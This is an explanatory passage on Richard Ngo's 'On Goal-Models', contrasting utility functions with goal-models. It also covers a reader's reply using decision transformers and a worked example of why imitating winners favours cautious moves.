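Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* suggested another alternative to utility functions in February 2026. A goal-model is like a model of the world, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as how much people consume. He describes goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to score every other cathedral by how far it is from that ideal.

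Ngo thinks it would be the wrong question to ask whether the architect prefers some probability of building one cathedral to a different probability of building another. If the architect has no answer, their preferences violate completeness. One of Ngo's readers suggests that a goal-model may still produce a partial or approximate ranking. If that ranking satisfies the other axioms, a set of utility functions can represent it.

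Ngo compares the architect to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This method works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a major company is far from that goal and must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed, as an expected utility maximiser with a single yes-or-no goal would. Ngo suggests that people choose such goals and plans to fit their identities, such as being successful or being a good person. This is a risky way to choose a plan, because people may ignore evidence that threatens those identities.

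Ngo calls the proposal "fairly inchoate", but a reader points to decision transformers, existing programs that pursue goals without a utility function. Such a program learns to predict how players act in recorded games. To play, it predicts what a player would do in a game that ends in a win, and does that.

As the reader notes, this doesn't reliably select the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90% of recorded players made a cautious move and won half their games, while 10% made a bold move and won 90% of theirs. Cautious wins then make up 45% of all games and bold wins 9%, so about 83% of winners made the cautious move. The program will therefore usually play cautiously, although an expected utility maximiser whose only goal was to win would always make the bold move.
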